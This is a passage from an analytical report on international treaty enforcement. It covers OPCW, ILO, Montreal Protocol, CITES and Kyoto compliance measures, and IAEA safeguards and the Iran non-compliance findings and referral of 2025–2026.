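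In April 2020 the OPCW's identification team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with a chlorine cylinder that broke through the roof of a hospital. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind the attacks, disclose any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this, according to *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the decision by which the OPCW's conference of member states suspended some of Syria's rights. The decision passed in April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Russia, China and Iran were among those voting against.

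Syria could no longer vote in the conference or the council, stand for election to the council, or hold office in the organisation. It stayed a member and still had to accept inspections and destroy its weapons. It could also attend meetings and submit documents, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

The suspension did the Syrian government little harm. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it "largely symbolic", though it did send a political signal. The Assad government never met the conditions for getting its vote back. In November 2023 the conference went further and used the clause on collective measures for the first time. According to the OPCW (2023), it recommended that members keep certain chemicals, dual-use manufacturing equipment and related technology from reaching Syria. Each state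 would do this under its own laws, so the measure could be no stronger than national export controls.

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and records to inspectors. The Assad government had declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW had reason to suspect about 100 more, AP (2026) reported. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets. The next month Syria amended its declaration to add facilities and munitions that Assad's officials had left out.

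Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back only after it had completed everything on the council's list. In November 2025 the conference relaxed this condition by letting the council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and stated in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that this set no precedent. The council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal that 67 states sponsored, according to DW. Abdulghany writes that ten days earlier, 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still open.

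The suspension did not bring Syria into compliance, which took a change of government. But it gave the OPCW something to offer the new government, and the members used this leverage while the work was still going on. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Because of this flexibility, a future violator may expect the members to soften its conditions too, despite what they wrote about precedent.

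Members have been more cautious with Russia. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero accuses Russian forces of using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine and asks the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in a 2023 election but has kept its vote in the conference.

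### Forced labour and the ILO's Article 33

The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives votes to employers and unions as well as governments. Its most serious form of investigation is a commission of inquiry. If a state ignores a commission's recommendations, Article 33 of the ILO constitution allows the Governing Body, its executive, to recommend to the annual conference any action it considers "wise and expedient". The original 1919 text mentioned economic measures, but a 1946 revision removed the phrase, so the article now leaves the choice of measures open.

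The ILO first used Article 33 more than eighty years after its founding. Workers' delegates had complained in 1996 about forced labour in Myanmar, where the army made villagers carry its supplies and build its roads and camps. In 1998 a commission reported that forced labour was widespread and called on the government to change the laws that permitted it, end it in practice and punish those responsible. In 1999 the ILO's conference cut off technical assistance to Myanmar, except for help in ending forced labour, and stopped inviting it to most meetings.

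In June 2000 the conference invoked Article 33, with effect from that November. It asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar and make sure they did not help its government continue forced labour. It also asked other international organisations to reconsider their work there. It did not require anyone to impose a particular sanction, and most members changed little.

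Myanmar nevertheless made concessions. Shortly before the measures took effect, the government issued an order making forced labour a punishable offence. It let an ILO team visit in 2001, accepted a resident liaison officer in 2002, and agreed to a complaints procedure for victims in 2007. But the army went on using forced labour in many areas. The conference lifted its restrictions in 2012 and 2013, after the military had begun to share power and the government had replaced the old laws. As in Syria, the largest improvement came with political change, but by then the ILO had an official in the country and a working complaints procedure.

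Belarus made fewer concessions. A commission of inquiry reported in 2004 that the government was obstructing independent trade unions, and the European Union withdrew tariff preferences from Belarus in 2007. The government then went further, jailing union leaders, and in 2022 its supreme court dissolved the main independent unions. The ILO conference invoked Article 33 in June 2023, nearly nineteen years after the commission's report, and asked members to review their relations with Belarus, much as it had with Myanmar. The government did not let the dissolved unions return. Western countries had already cut much of their trade with Belarus over its 2020 election and its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia bought much of what they had stopped buying.

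The conference used the article against Myanmar again in June 2025. The military had seized power in 2021, and a new commission had found both forced labour and the suppression of unions. The conference again asked governments, employers and unions to ensure that their dealings with the military authorities did not help these abuses continue. It is too early to judge the resolution's results, but one clear obstacle is that Myanmar earns much of its foreign currency from gas sold to Thailand and China, and a request from the ILO does not oblige either country to stop buying.

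### Money and market access under the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 ozone treaty helps members that struggle to comply and restricts trade with states that stay out. When a member misses a target, or expects to, a committee of ten member states examines the case and proposes a response to the full meeting of the parties. The agreed responses are assistance, a formal caution, and the suspension of rights under the treaty, including the rights to trade in controlled chemicals and to receive funding. A special fund has paid more than $4 billion towards developing countries' compliance costs.

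Russia, the hardest early case, announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals. The parties made financial help conditional on regular progress reports and, over Russia's objections, restricted its exports of the chemicals. Donors then helped pay to close the factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. Russia's industrial collapse had already cut demand, so it is hard to tell from this case what the export limits would have achieved without the money.

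Article 4 penalized countries that stayed out of the treaty by restricting their trade with members. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving that it followed the treaty's limits. A country that made refrigerators for export therefore risked losing its chemical supplies and its customers if it didn't join. South Korea, which had such an industry, joined in 1992. By 2009, every UN member had ratified the treaty.

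Downs and colleagues point out that most of the early cuts came before ratification, and this still applies to the countries that cut first. The trade limits probably did more to bring in later members, which could otherwise have become a refuge for CFC producers. They also discourage exit. A member can leave on a year's notice, but it then faces the same trade limits as any other non-member.

### Trade suspensions for wildlife

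The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) regulates trade in about 40,000 species of animals and plants through export and import permits. The treaty has no penalty clause, but its members built a system of trade suspensions from two of its articles. Article XIII lets the secretariat ask a state to explain a problem and lets the members recommend a response. Article XIV lets any member adopt stricter trade rules than the treaty requires.

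Countries typically breach the treaty by lacking laws against illegal trade, failing to file trade reports for several years, or allowing exports that threaten a species. The secretariat first asks for an explanation and offers help. If the problem continues, a committee of member states warns the country and sets a deadline. The committee can then recommend that all members stop trading with the country in one species or in every species the treaty covers. This is easy to carry out because customs officers in importing countries only have to stop accepting permits from that country.

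Exporting countries often respond quickly to a suspension. The committee recommended one against Thailand in 1991 because of weak controls, and lifted it in 1992 after Thailand passed a new wildlife law. Italy, a rich member of the European Community, faced a suspension in 1992 and won provisional relief within a year. In March 2023 the secretariat announced a suspension of commercial trade with Mexico because its plan to stop illegal fishing for totoaba, a fish, was inadequate. The nets used to catch totoaba also kill the vaquita, a porpoise with perhaps ten left at the time. Mexico submitted a better plan, and the suspension ended in April, after less than three weeks.

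Other countries have stayed under suspension for years, including Somalia and Djibouti, which each spent well over a decade on the list. Both had little legal wildlife trade to lose, and Somalia barely had a functioning government to pass the law. A success rate based on the list would also be hard to interpret, because the committee often lifts a suspension when a country passes a law or submits a plan. Mexico's suspension, for example, ended after it revised its plan, long before anyone could tell whether the plan would save any vaquitas.

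Leaving a treaty does not always free a country from the treaty's trade rules. Members of CITES suspended wildlife trade with the United Arab Emirates in 1985, and the country left the treaty in 1988. But Article X requires members to demand comparable documents from non-members, so leaving did not give the country unconditional access to their markets. It rejoined in 1990.

### How Canada left Kyoto

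Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada committed to cut its average greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012 to 6 percent below their 1990 level. By 2009 its emissions were about 17 percent above the 1990 level. The treaty let a country cover an excess by buying permits from others. If it did not buy enough, the enforcement branch of the compliance committee would deduct the remaining excess, plus a 30 percent penalty, from its allowance for the next period. The country would also have to submit a plan and could no longer sell permits.

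Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that had an allowance of 100 units and emitted 120 would start the next five-year period with 26 fewer units, the 20 it owed plus a penalty of 6. This works like a loan at about 5.4 percent interest a year. The country also had some control over the repayment, because countries had to negotiate their allowances for the next period. One that expected a deduction could demand a larger allowance or refuse a new target. Losing the right to sell permits had no effect on a country that had none to spare. The penalties also had a weak legal basis, because Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for any binding consequences, and the parties had adopted these by an ordinary decision.

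Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on permits. Article 27 allowed a country to leave on one year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the commitment period ended. The enforcement branch never ruled on Canada's emissions target.

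The same branch had more success with countries that wanted the trading rights it could withhold. In April 2008 it suspended Greece from permit trading because the Greek system for measuring emissions fell short of the rules. Greece fixed the system and regained its rights that November. Bulgaria, which had surplus permits to sell, lost access in 2010 and recovered it within eight months. These breaches were also much cheaper to fix than Canada's, so the comparison overstates the penalty's effect.

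### The price of leaving

A government that can leave a treaty compares the penalty for staying with the cost of leaving and chooses the smaller. If the penalty is $10 billion and leaving would cost $2 billion, the penalty deters no more than a $2 billion one would. In the condition for deterrence given earlier, d × r × L > G, the loss L therefore cannot exceed the cost of leaving. Doubling a treaty's penalties without making it more expensive to leave may add no deterrence.

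Members have leverage over a state that violates or leaves an agreement if they can withhold a benefit that the state values, cannot easily replace, and can get only from them. CFC supplies and export markets met these conditions for South Korea, and the wildlife market met them for Thailand. Assad cared little about Syria's vote. Belarus valued its foreign trade, but Russia was unwilling to restrict it. Advanced AI chips would be a strong candidate for this kind of leverage today, because few countries can make them.

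Treaty designers can also deter withdrawal directly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members may not trade some industrial chemicals with states outside the treaty, so leaving would hurt a country's chemical industry. A state that leaves the ILO must give two years' notice, and it remains bound by the labour conventions it has ratified for as long as their terms provide. A similar rule could have required Canada to settle its excess emissions before withdrawing. However, states may refuse to join a treaty that is hard to leave, and someone must still enforce any duties that continue after withdrawal.

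### Does exclusion end monitoring?

A common objection to exclusion is that it may put the violator out of inspectors' reach, so that other states know least about the country that most worries them. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, shows the effect of losing inspections. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was in breach because it had refused to resume inspections, and in February Russia suspended its participation. Both countries promised to respect the limits on warheads and delivery systems, but without inspections neither could properly confirm that the other was doing so. However, Wasil and colleagues also record that Russia had halted inspections in August 2022, before the accusation, which shows that a violator can end monitoring whether or not anyone has tried to exclude it.

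Bodies can reduce the risk by withdrawing privileges while leaving duties in place. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to expel a state, and the 2021 decision on Syria left the country's obligations in place. The OPCW's teams kept working on the gaps in Syria's declaration, though Assad's officials obstructed them. When his government fell, the OPCW already had a list of unanswered questions and suspected sites. In Myanmar, ILO pressure led to more monitoring, because the government accepted the liaison officer in the hope of relief.

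Some monitoring does not need the violator's permission. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years despite a worldwide ban on its production. The next year, researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities closed illegal plants, and emissions fell. Those stations could still have detected the emissions if China had been expelled from the Montreal Protocol, but getting Chinese officials to act would have been harder. Inspectors have no comparable way to see inside a closed warehouse, so the objection to expulsion is stronger for weapons than for gases.

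Monitoring also costs money, and members can end it by failing to pay. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned in October 2026 that late dues, particularly from the United States, might force the organisation to cut back its work in Syria. Syria was cooperating at the time and had handed over more than 100,000 documents on its old weapons programme.

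## How nuclear inspectors find and report a violation

Most IAEA inspections concern nuclear material that a government has declared. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five members keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire them and must accept safeguards, meaning the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the IAEA uses to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Their safeguards agreements cover all the nuclear material in the country, including any that the government has not declared. But inspectors have much better tools for checking a declaration than for finding what it leaves out.

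### How much material matters, and how soon

The IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, up to 5 percent of ordinary reactor fuel and about 90 percent of weapons-grade uranium. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235. The 25 kg refers only to the uranium-235, so a significant quantity of uranium enriched to 60 percent weighs about 42 kg (25 ÷ 0.6).

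A state could make a bomb with less material than the IAEA's figures indicate. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long urged the agency to lower its figures.

The IAEA also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. These goals reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Spent fuel takes one to three months, because the state must first extract the plutonium. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already in metal form takes only seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still detect the loss after the state had made the parts.

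### Accounts, seals and samples

A state starts by declaring how much nuclear material it has and where, and by giving the IAEA the design of each plant. It then reports every change. Inspectors audit the records, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and measure the radiation from some of them. At plants that process material in bulk, they also calculate whether any is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

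Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 103 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for, and they have to judge whether someone took it or the measurements were slightly off.

That judgement gets harder as plants get bigger. A large reprocessing plant might extract 8,000 kg of plutonium from spent fuel each year. A measurement error of 1 percent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Doing the calculation every month reduces the error to about 7 kg each time, but someone could still steal a little every month.

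The IAEA watches nuclear material as well as measuring it. Inspectors put seals on containers that nobody should need to open, and cameras record activity around them. As long as the seals are intact and the recordings complete, inspectors have what they call "continuity of knowledge" and can rely on their last measurement. If a state removes the cameras, inspectors must measure everything again when they return, and they may never be able to reconstruct what happened in between.

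Environmental samples can reveal activities that a state has not declared. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and laboratories examine the dust. A single microscopic particle can show the uranium's enrichment level. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but the samples pointed to several occasions over three years.

A trace shows that material was present but not how it got there. When inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iranian officials blamed contaminated second-hand equipment from abroad. The IAEA later compared the particles with samples from Pakistani centrifuge parts and concluded that the contamination explained most of them.

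### Looking beyond the declared sites

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and found its declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was building a secret enrichment programme, partly in nearby buildings that the inspectors did not visit. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities, and the accounts of nuclear material gave inspectors little reason to look elsewhere.

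The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already at the site, and can take samples. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but accepting one is voluntary. Iran signed one and applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it.

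The ordinary agreements also allow special inspections, which can go beyond declared sites when the IAEA considers its information inadequate. The only one it has carried out was in Romania in 1992, at the government's request. It demanded one in North Korea in 1993 to examine two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The state must still let inspectors in, so the main value of a special inspection may be that refusing one is itself evidence.

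### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, the head of the Agency's staff, who must pass the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board must call on the state to remedy any non-compliance it "finds to have occurred", and must report it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly (the referral). In practice, Directors General tend to describe what inspectors found and leave the formal finding of non-compliance to the Board.

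The IAEA's Board of Governors can find a country in violation by a simple majority of members present and voting, not counting abstentions. Its 2011 finding against Syria passed with 17 votes, fewer than half of its members, because only six voted against. Russia and China have no veto on the Board, though they can veto action the UN Security Council might take in response to a finding.

The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. In both 2005 and 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance and postponed the report. Article III.B.4 separately requires the Agency to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence, even if the Board has not found non-compliance.

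The Agency can do little on its own. If a state fails to correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment supplied through the Agency. It can also recommend suspending the state's membership rights, which needs a two-thirds vote of the General Conference of all members. These measures matter little to a government that has built its own centrifuges. When the Board cut most aid to North Korea in June 1994, the country left the Agency within days.

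### What counts as non-compliance

No treaty or IAEA rule defines "non-compliance", even though a state found in non-compliance can be referred to the Security Council. In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, argues that the term should mean a breach serious enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement. The clearest example is diversion, or using nuclear material for a weapon. He also includes refusal to cooperate, such as blocking a special inspection.

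The officials who negotiated the standard safeguards agreement in the early 1970s knew that inspectors were unlikely to find a finished bomb, so they gave the Board two provisions for uncertain cases. Paragraph 18 lets it demand any step that is "essential and urgent" for verification. Paragraph 19 lets it report a state without proving that a bomb programme exists, if the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance.

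Not every gap in the accounts is a violation. Carlson says the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the Board needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not. It must also seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. When a state has hidden material, he presumes that it may have been part of a weapons effort, and the state has to show otherwise. A state's refusal to cooperate can justify finding a violation even without a conclusion about diversion, because the refusal prevents the Agency from reaching one.

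Leaving the term undefined lets the Board judge each case on its circumstances, but it also allows member governments to consider their relations with the accused country. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982 and used lasers in 2000 to enrich a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. Egypt had also failed to report nuclear material and experiments. The Board treated both cases as serious but made no finding of non-compliance. Carlson attributes the failures to poor training, misunderstanding and weak national regulators, and says the Board may reasonably consider such explanations. Both governments also cooperated with inspectors.

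These are good reasons for leniency, but the Board has not applied them consistently. It reported Romania over roughly 0.1 grams of plutonium, less than South Korea had separated, even though Romania's new government had asked for the inspection. South Korea was an American ally, and its sophisticated nuclear industry makes its case harder to attribute to poor training.

### The record

Carlson counts six states that the Board has reported for non-compliance. The table adds the second case against Iran and the two states that the Board discussed without making a finding. The year beside each state is when the Board made its finding or, for those two, first discussed the case.

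| State | How the breach came to light | Discovery to finding | Finding to referral | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq (1991) | Defectors, and inspections after the Gulf War | About 3 weeks | Immediate | Inspectors dismantled the programme under Security Council orders |
| Romania (1992) | A new government asked for an inspection | A few months | Immediate | No penalty |
| North Korea (1993) | Inspectors' samples, then US satellite images | Under 11 months | Immediate | Froze plutonium production in 1994, left the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 |
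| Libya (2004) | The government confessed after talks with the US and Britain | Under 3 months | Immediate | Gave up the programme |
| Iran (2005) | An exiled opposition group named secret sites | 3 years 1 month | Over 4 months | UN sanctions, then the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Syria (2011) | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007 | 3 years 9 months | Immediate | The Security Council took no action |
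| Iran (2025) | Israeli intelligence, then inspectors' samples in 2019 | About 6 years | Nearly 15 months | Unresolved |
| South Korea (2004) | The government declared past experiments | No finding | None | The Board expressed serious concern |
| Egypt (2005) | Scientists' publications, then inspections | No finding | None | Egypt corrected its declarations |

The Board acted within months when a state had confessed, lost a war or openly refused an inspection. When a government disputed the evidence and kept offering partial explanations, the Board took more than three years. Board members chose much of that delay, because they hoped the government would cooperate or did not want to disrupt negotiations.

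### Iran's first referral

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Under the rules Iran then followed, it had to submit a plant's design only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so the unfinished Natanz plant was not in itself a clear breach. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to inform the Agency as soon as it decides to build a plant.

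The visits that followed uncovered violations. Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it, and had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared experiments. In November 2003 the Director General reported an 18-year pattern of concealment. The Board still held off because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment.

Iran resumed work on converting uranium in August 2005. On 24 September the Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when Iran refused.

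The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors more access. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, which takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in 2022 it removed many of the Agency's cameras. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium stockpile, but they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

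### The finding of June 2025

The second case began with documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The documents led inspectors to places Iran had never declared, including another warehouse at Turquzabad, where samples taken in 2019 contained particles of processed uranium. The investigation eventually covered several sites, and the Board passed a series of resolutions calling on Iran to explain the traces. One passed in June 2024 by 20 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024).

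At the Board's request, Director General Rafael Grossi produced a full assessment in May 2025. The United States, Britain, France and Germany summarised the evidence in a statement introducing a resolution on the assessment, which the UK government published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites that were part of a secret programme until the early 2000s. It had kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, and the Agency did not know where the material or equipment had gone. Iran had also demolished buildings at key moments in the investigation, despite requests to preserve them.

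Most of this evidence concerned old activities. Grossi reported that he could not rule out undeclared nuclear material in Iran or give assurance that its programme was entirely peaceful, but he did not report that Iran was building a bomb.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Reuters reported that 19 members voted for the resolution, 3 voted against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstained. The resolution deferred the decision on when to report to the Security Council and what the report would contain. Its four sponsors presented this delay as a final opportunity for Iran to cooperate.

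Some later accounts give a different date. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), an article in Arms Control Today, places the finding in June 2026, but the resolution of that month, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dates the Board's finding to 12 June 2025. The year matters to the argument about blame because the finding came before the air strikes on Iran, not a year after them.

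### The strikes and the missing uranium

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the vote. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. According to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), the Agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Grossi maintained that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement.

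Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. That much would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities, which is why officials often say that Iran has enough for ten bombs if it enriches the material further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that the estimate is for 13 June 2025, not the present. Nobody outside Iran has publicly accounted for the stock since then. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters report, says the IAEA believes more than 200 kg is still at one site. By mid-November 2026, the Agency had not checked the material for 17 months, although it aims to detect the loss of such material within one month.

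The Agency regained some access. In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. That November, the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had not hit. They did not get into the bombed enrichment plants. Meanwhile, European governments used the snapback rule in the 2015 deal to bring back the old UN sanctions.

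On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution demanding information about the uranium and the bombed sites, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. Attacks resumed early in 2026 and grew into a longer war, and the IAEA (2026) focused first on the risk of a radiation leak.

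### The second referral

The Board took up the uranium again on 10 June 2026 and passed a resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The remaining member could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to the Associated Press. In the resolution, the Board cited the 2025 finding and also invoked paragraph 19, stating that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. It used the language of paragraph 18 to call it "essential and urgent" that Iran account for its material and let inspectors check it. The Board again postponed the referral but said it was ready to consider making it.

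Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility over the following months, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), another joint statement by the four Western sponsors. The sponsors said the Board had put off its duty to report five times, in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to ask Grossi to send its resolutions to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

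The referral added no sanctions, as IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) points out, and Russia and China can veto any new ones. The referral's sponsors said it was meant only to fulfil the Board's duty under the Statute and defend the Agency's authority. But other governments may reasonably conclude that a mandatory step is optional if it can wait 15 months for a more convenient time.

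Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" and argued that inspections were impossible during the war (Associated Press, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran had never been in non-compliance, because the supposed violations resulted from the attacks.

Baghaei's version cannot be right, because the Board made its finding before the bombing began, and the finding concerned uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain since 2019. Najafi's argument is stronger against the newer complaint about the bombed sites. Carlson notes that safeguards agreements allow a state to limit access temporarily when it has good reason, such as a serious safety problem, but the state must promptly work with the Agency on other ways to do the checks. A state under air attack surely has good reason to keep inspectors away from a damaged plant for a while.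 Withholding a written account of where the uranium is is harder to justify, unless Iran can show that the account would help its enemies find targets.

Iran says it fears this. In November 2026 it complained to the Agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that inspection data would stay confidential. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) also reports that Iran refused to discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening further attacks.

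The IAEA's report of 13 November also raised a more specific concern, about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the Agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. They have never been inside, and according to Libnanews they do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) notes that Iran had not let them return to any of the bombed sites either.

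Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, on 12–15 September 2026. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) calls this their only visit since the strikes of June 2025, but that conflicts with what the IAEA told its Board about inspections in November 2025.

When the Board met on 18 November 2026, Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, reports that the Western sponsors told the Board no technical obstacle prevented visits to the damaged plants. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Najafi replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect. Inspectors need some protection from attack before they can work in the damaged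 plants, and the Agency has no power to provide it.

### Who found the breaches

Of the six states that the Board has reported, only North Korea first came under suspicion mainly because of the inspectors' own measurements. Iraq's violations came to light through defectors and its defeat in war, Romania's through a change of government, and those of the other three through foreign intelligence or exiles. Even in the second Iranian case, inspectors relied on Israeli documents to know where to look.

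This is a poor record for finding secret programmes, but much of the purpose of safeguards is to make it risky to use declared reactors and fuel, which would otherwise be the quickest route to a bomb. No state is known to have secretly removed a significant quantity of declared material from under the IAEA's seals and cameras. Iraq came close after invading Kuwait in 1990, when it planned to take highly enriched fuel from its research reactors between inspections, but the Gulf War interrupted the plan.

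States that never tried to build a bomb are harder to count. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Safeguards probably helped, because governments could give up weapons with more confidence that their neighbours were doing the same. But American and Soviet pressure, security alliances, export controls and the cost of a bomb also held numbers down, and no study can show how many countries would have nuclear weapons if there had been no inspectors.

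Inspectors are also more useful after a tip than the list of failures suggests. An exile group can have political motives, and foreign intelligence may be wrong or look like propaganda. In Iran and Syria, inspectors collected their own samples, so other governments could not easily dismiss the findings as Israeli or American claims. Inspectors can also clear a state. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and their own search teams later confirmed the Agency's finding.

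Safeguards therefore need outside help most in detecting secret programmes. The Additional Protocol reduces that need, but even the states that most worry their neighbours can decline to apply it, as Iran has since 2021.

### Correct findings and war

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, uses Iran to argue that trusted inspectors are not enough to prevent a crisis. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the 2025 bombing, he observed that the IAEA had good access to Iran's programme and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, but Israel and the United States attacked anyway. He still thinks a similar body for AI may be necessary, though he warns that some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or less. Iraq in 2003 supports his point even more strongly, because the correct finding there was that the alleged programme did not exist.

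Defenders of the Agency reply that a verifier should answer for whether it detects violations, and governments for how they respond. The four Western sponsors made the same distinction in September 2026, saying that the inspectors "have done their job" and that it was time for the Board to do the same. That seems fair. In the condition for deterrence given earlier, d × r × L > G, inspectors can raise the chance of detection, *d*, but they don't control the response or how much it hurts, so it seems wrong to blame them for the war.

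But the reply does not settle how much governments can learn from inspections. Inspectors cannot determine a government's intentions by measuring its uranium. Brundage points out that American and Israeli officials seemed to disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, the question that mattered most for the decision to attack. The June 2025 finding did not settle that question because it concerned Iran's failure to explain old material.

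There is also no good evidence that the finding caused the attack. Israel struck one day after the vote, but it could not have prepared an operation of that size in a day. The vote may have made the attack easier to defend politically, and partly for that reason, Iranian officials now treat the inspectors as partisan. If other governments come to believe that inspections help their enemies choose targets, they will have a reason to let inspectors see less.

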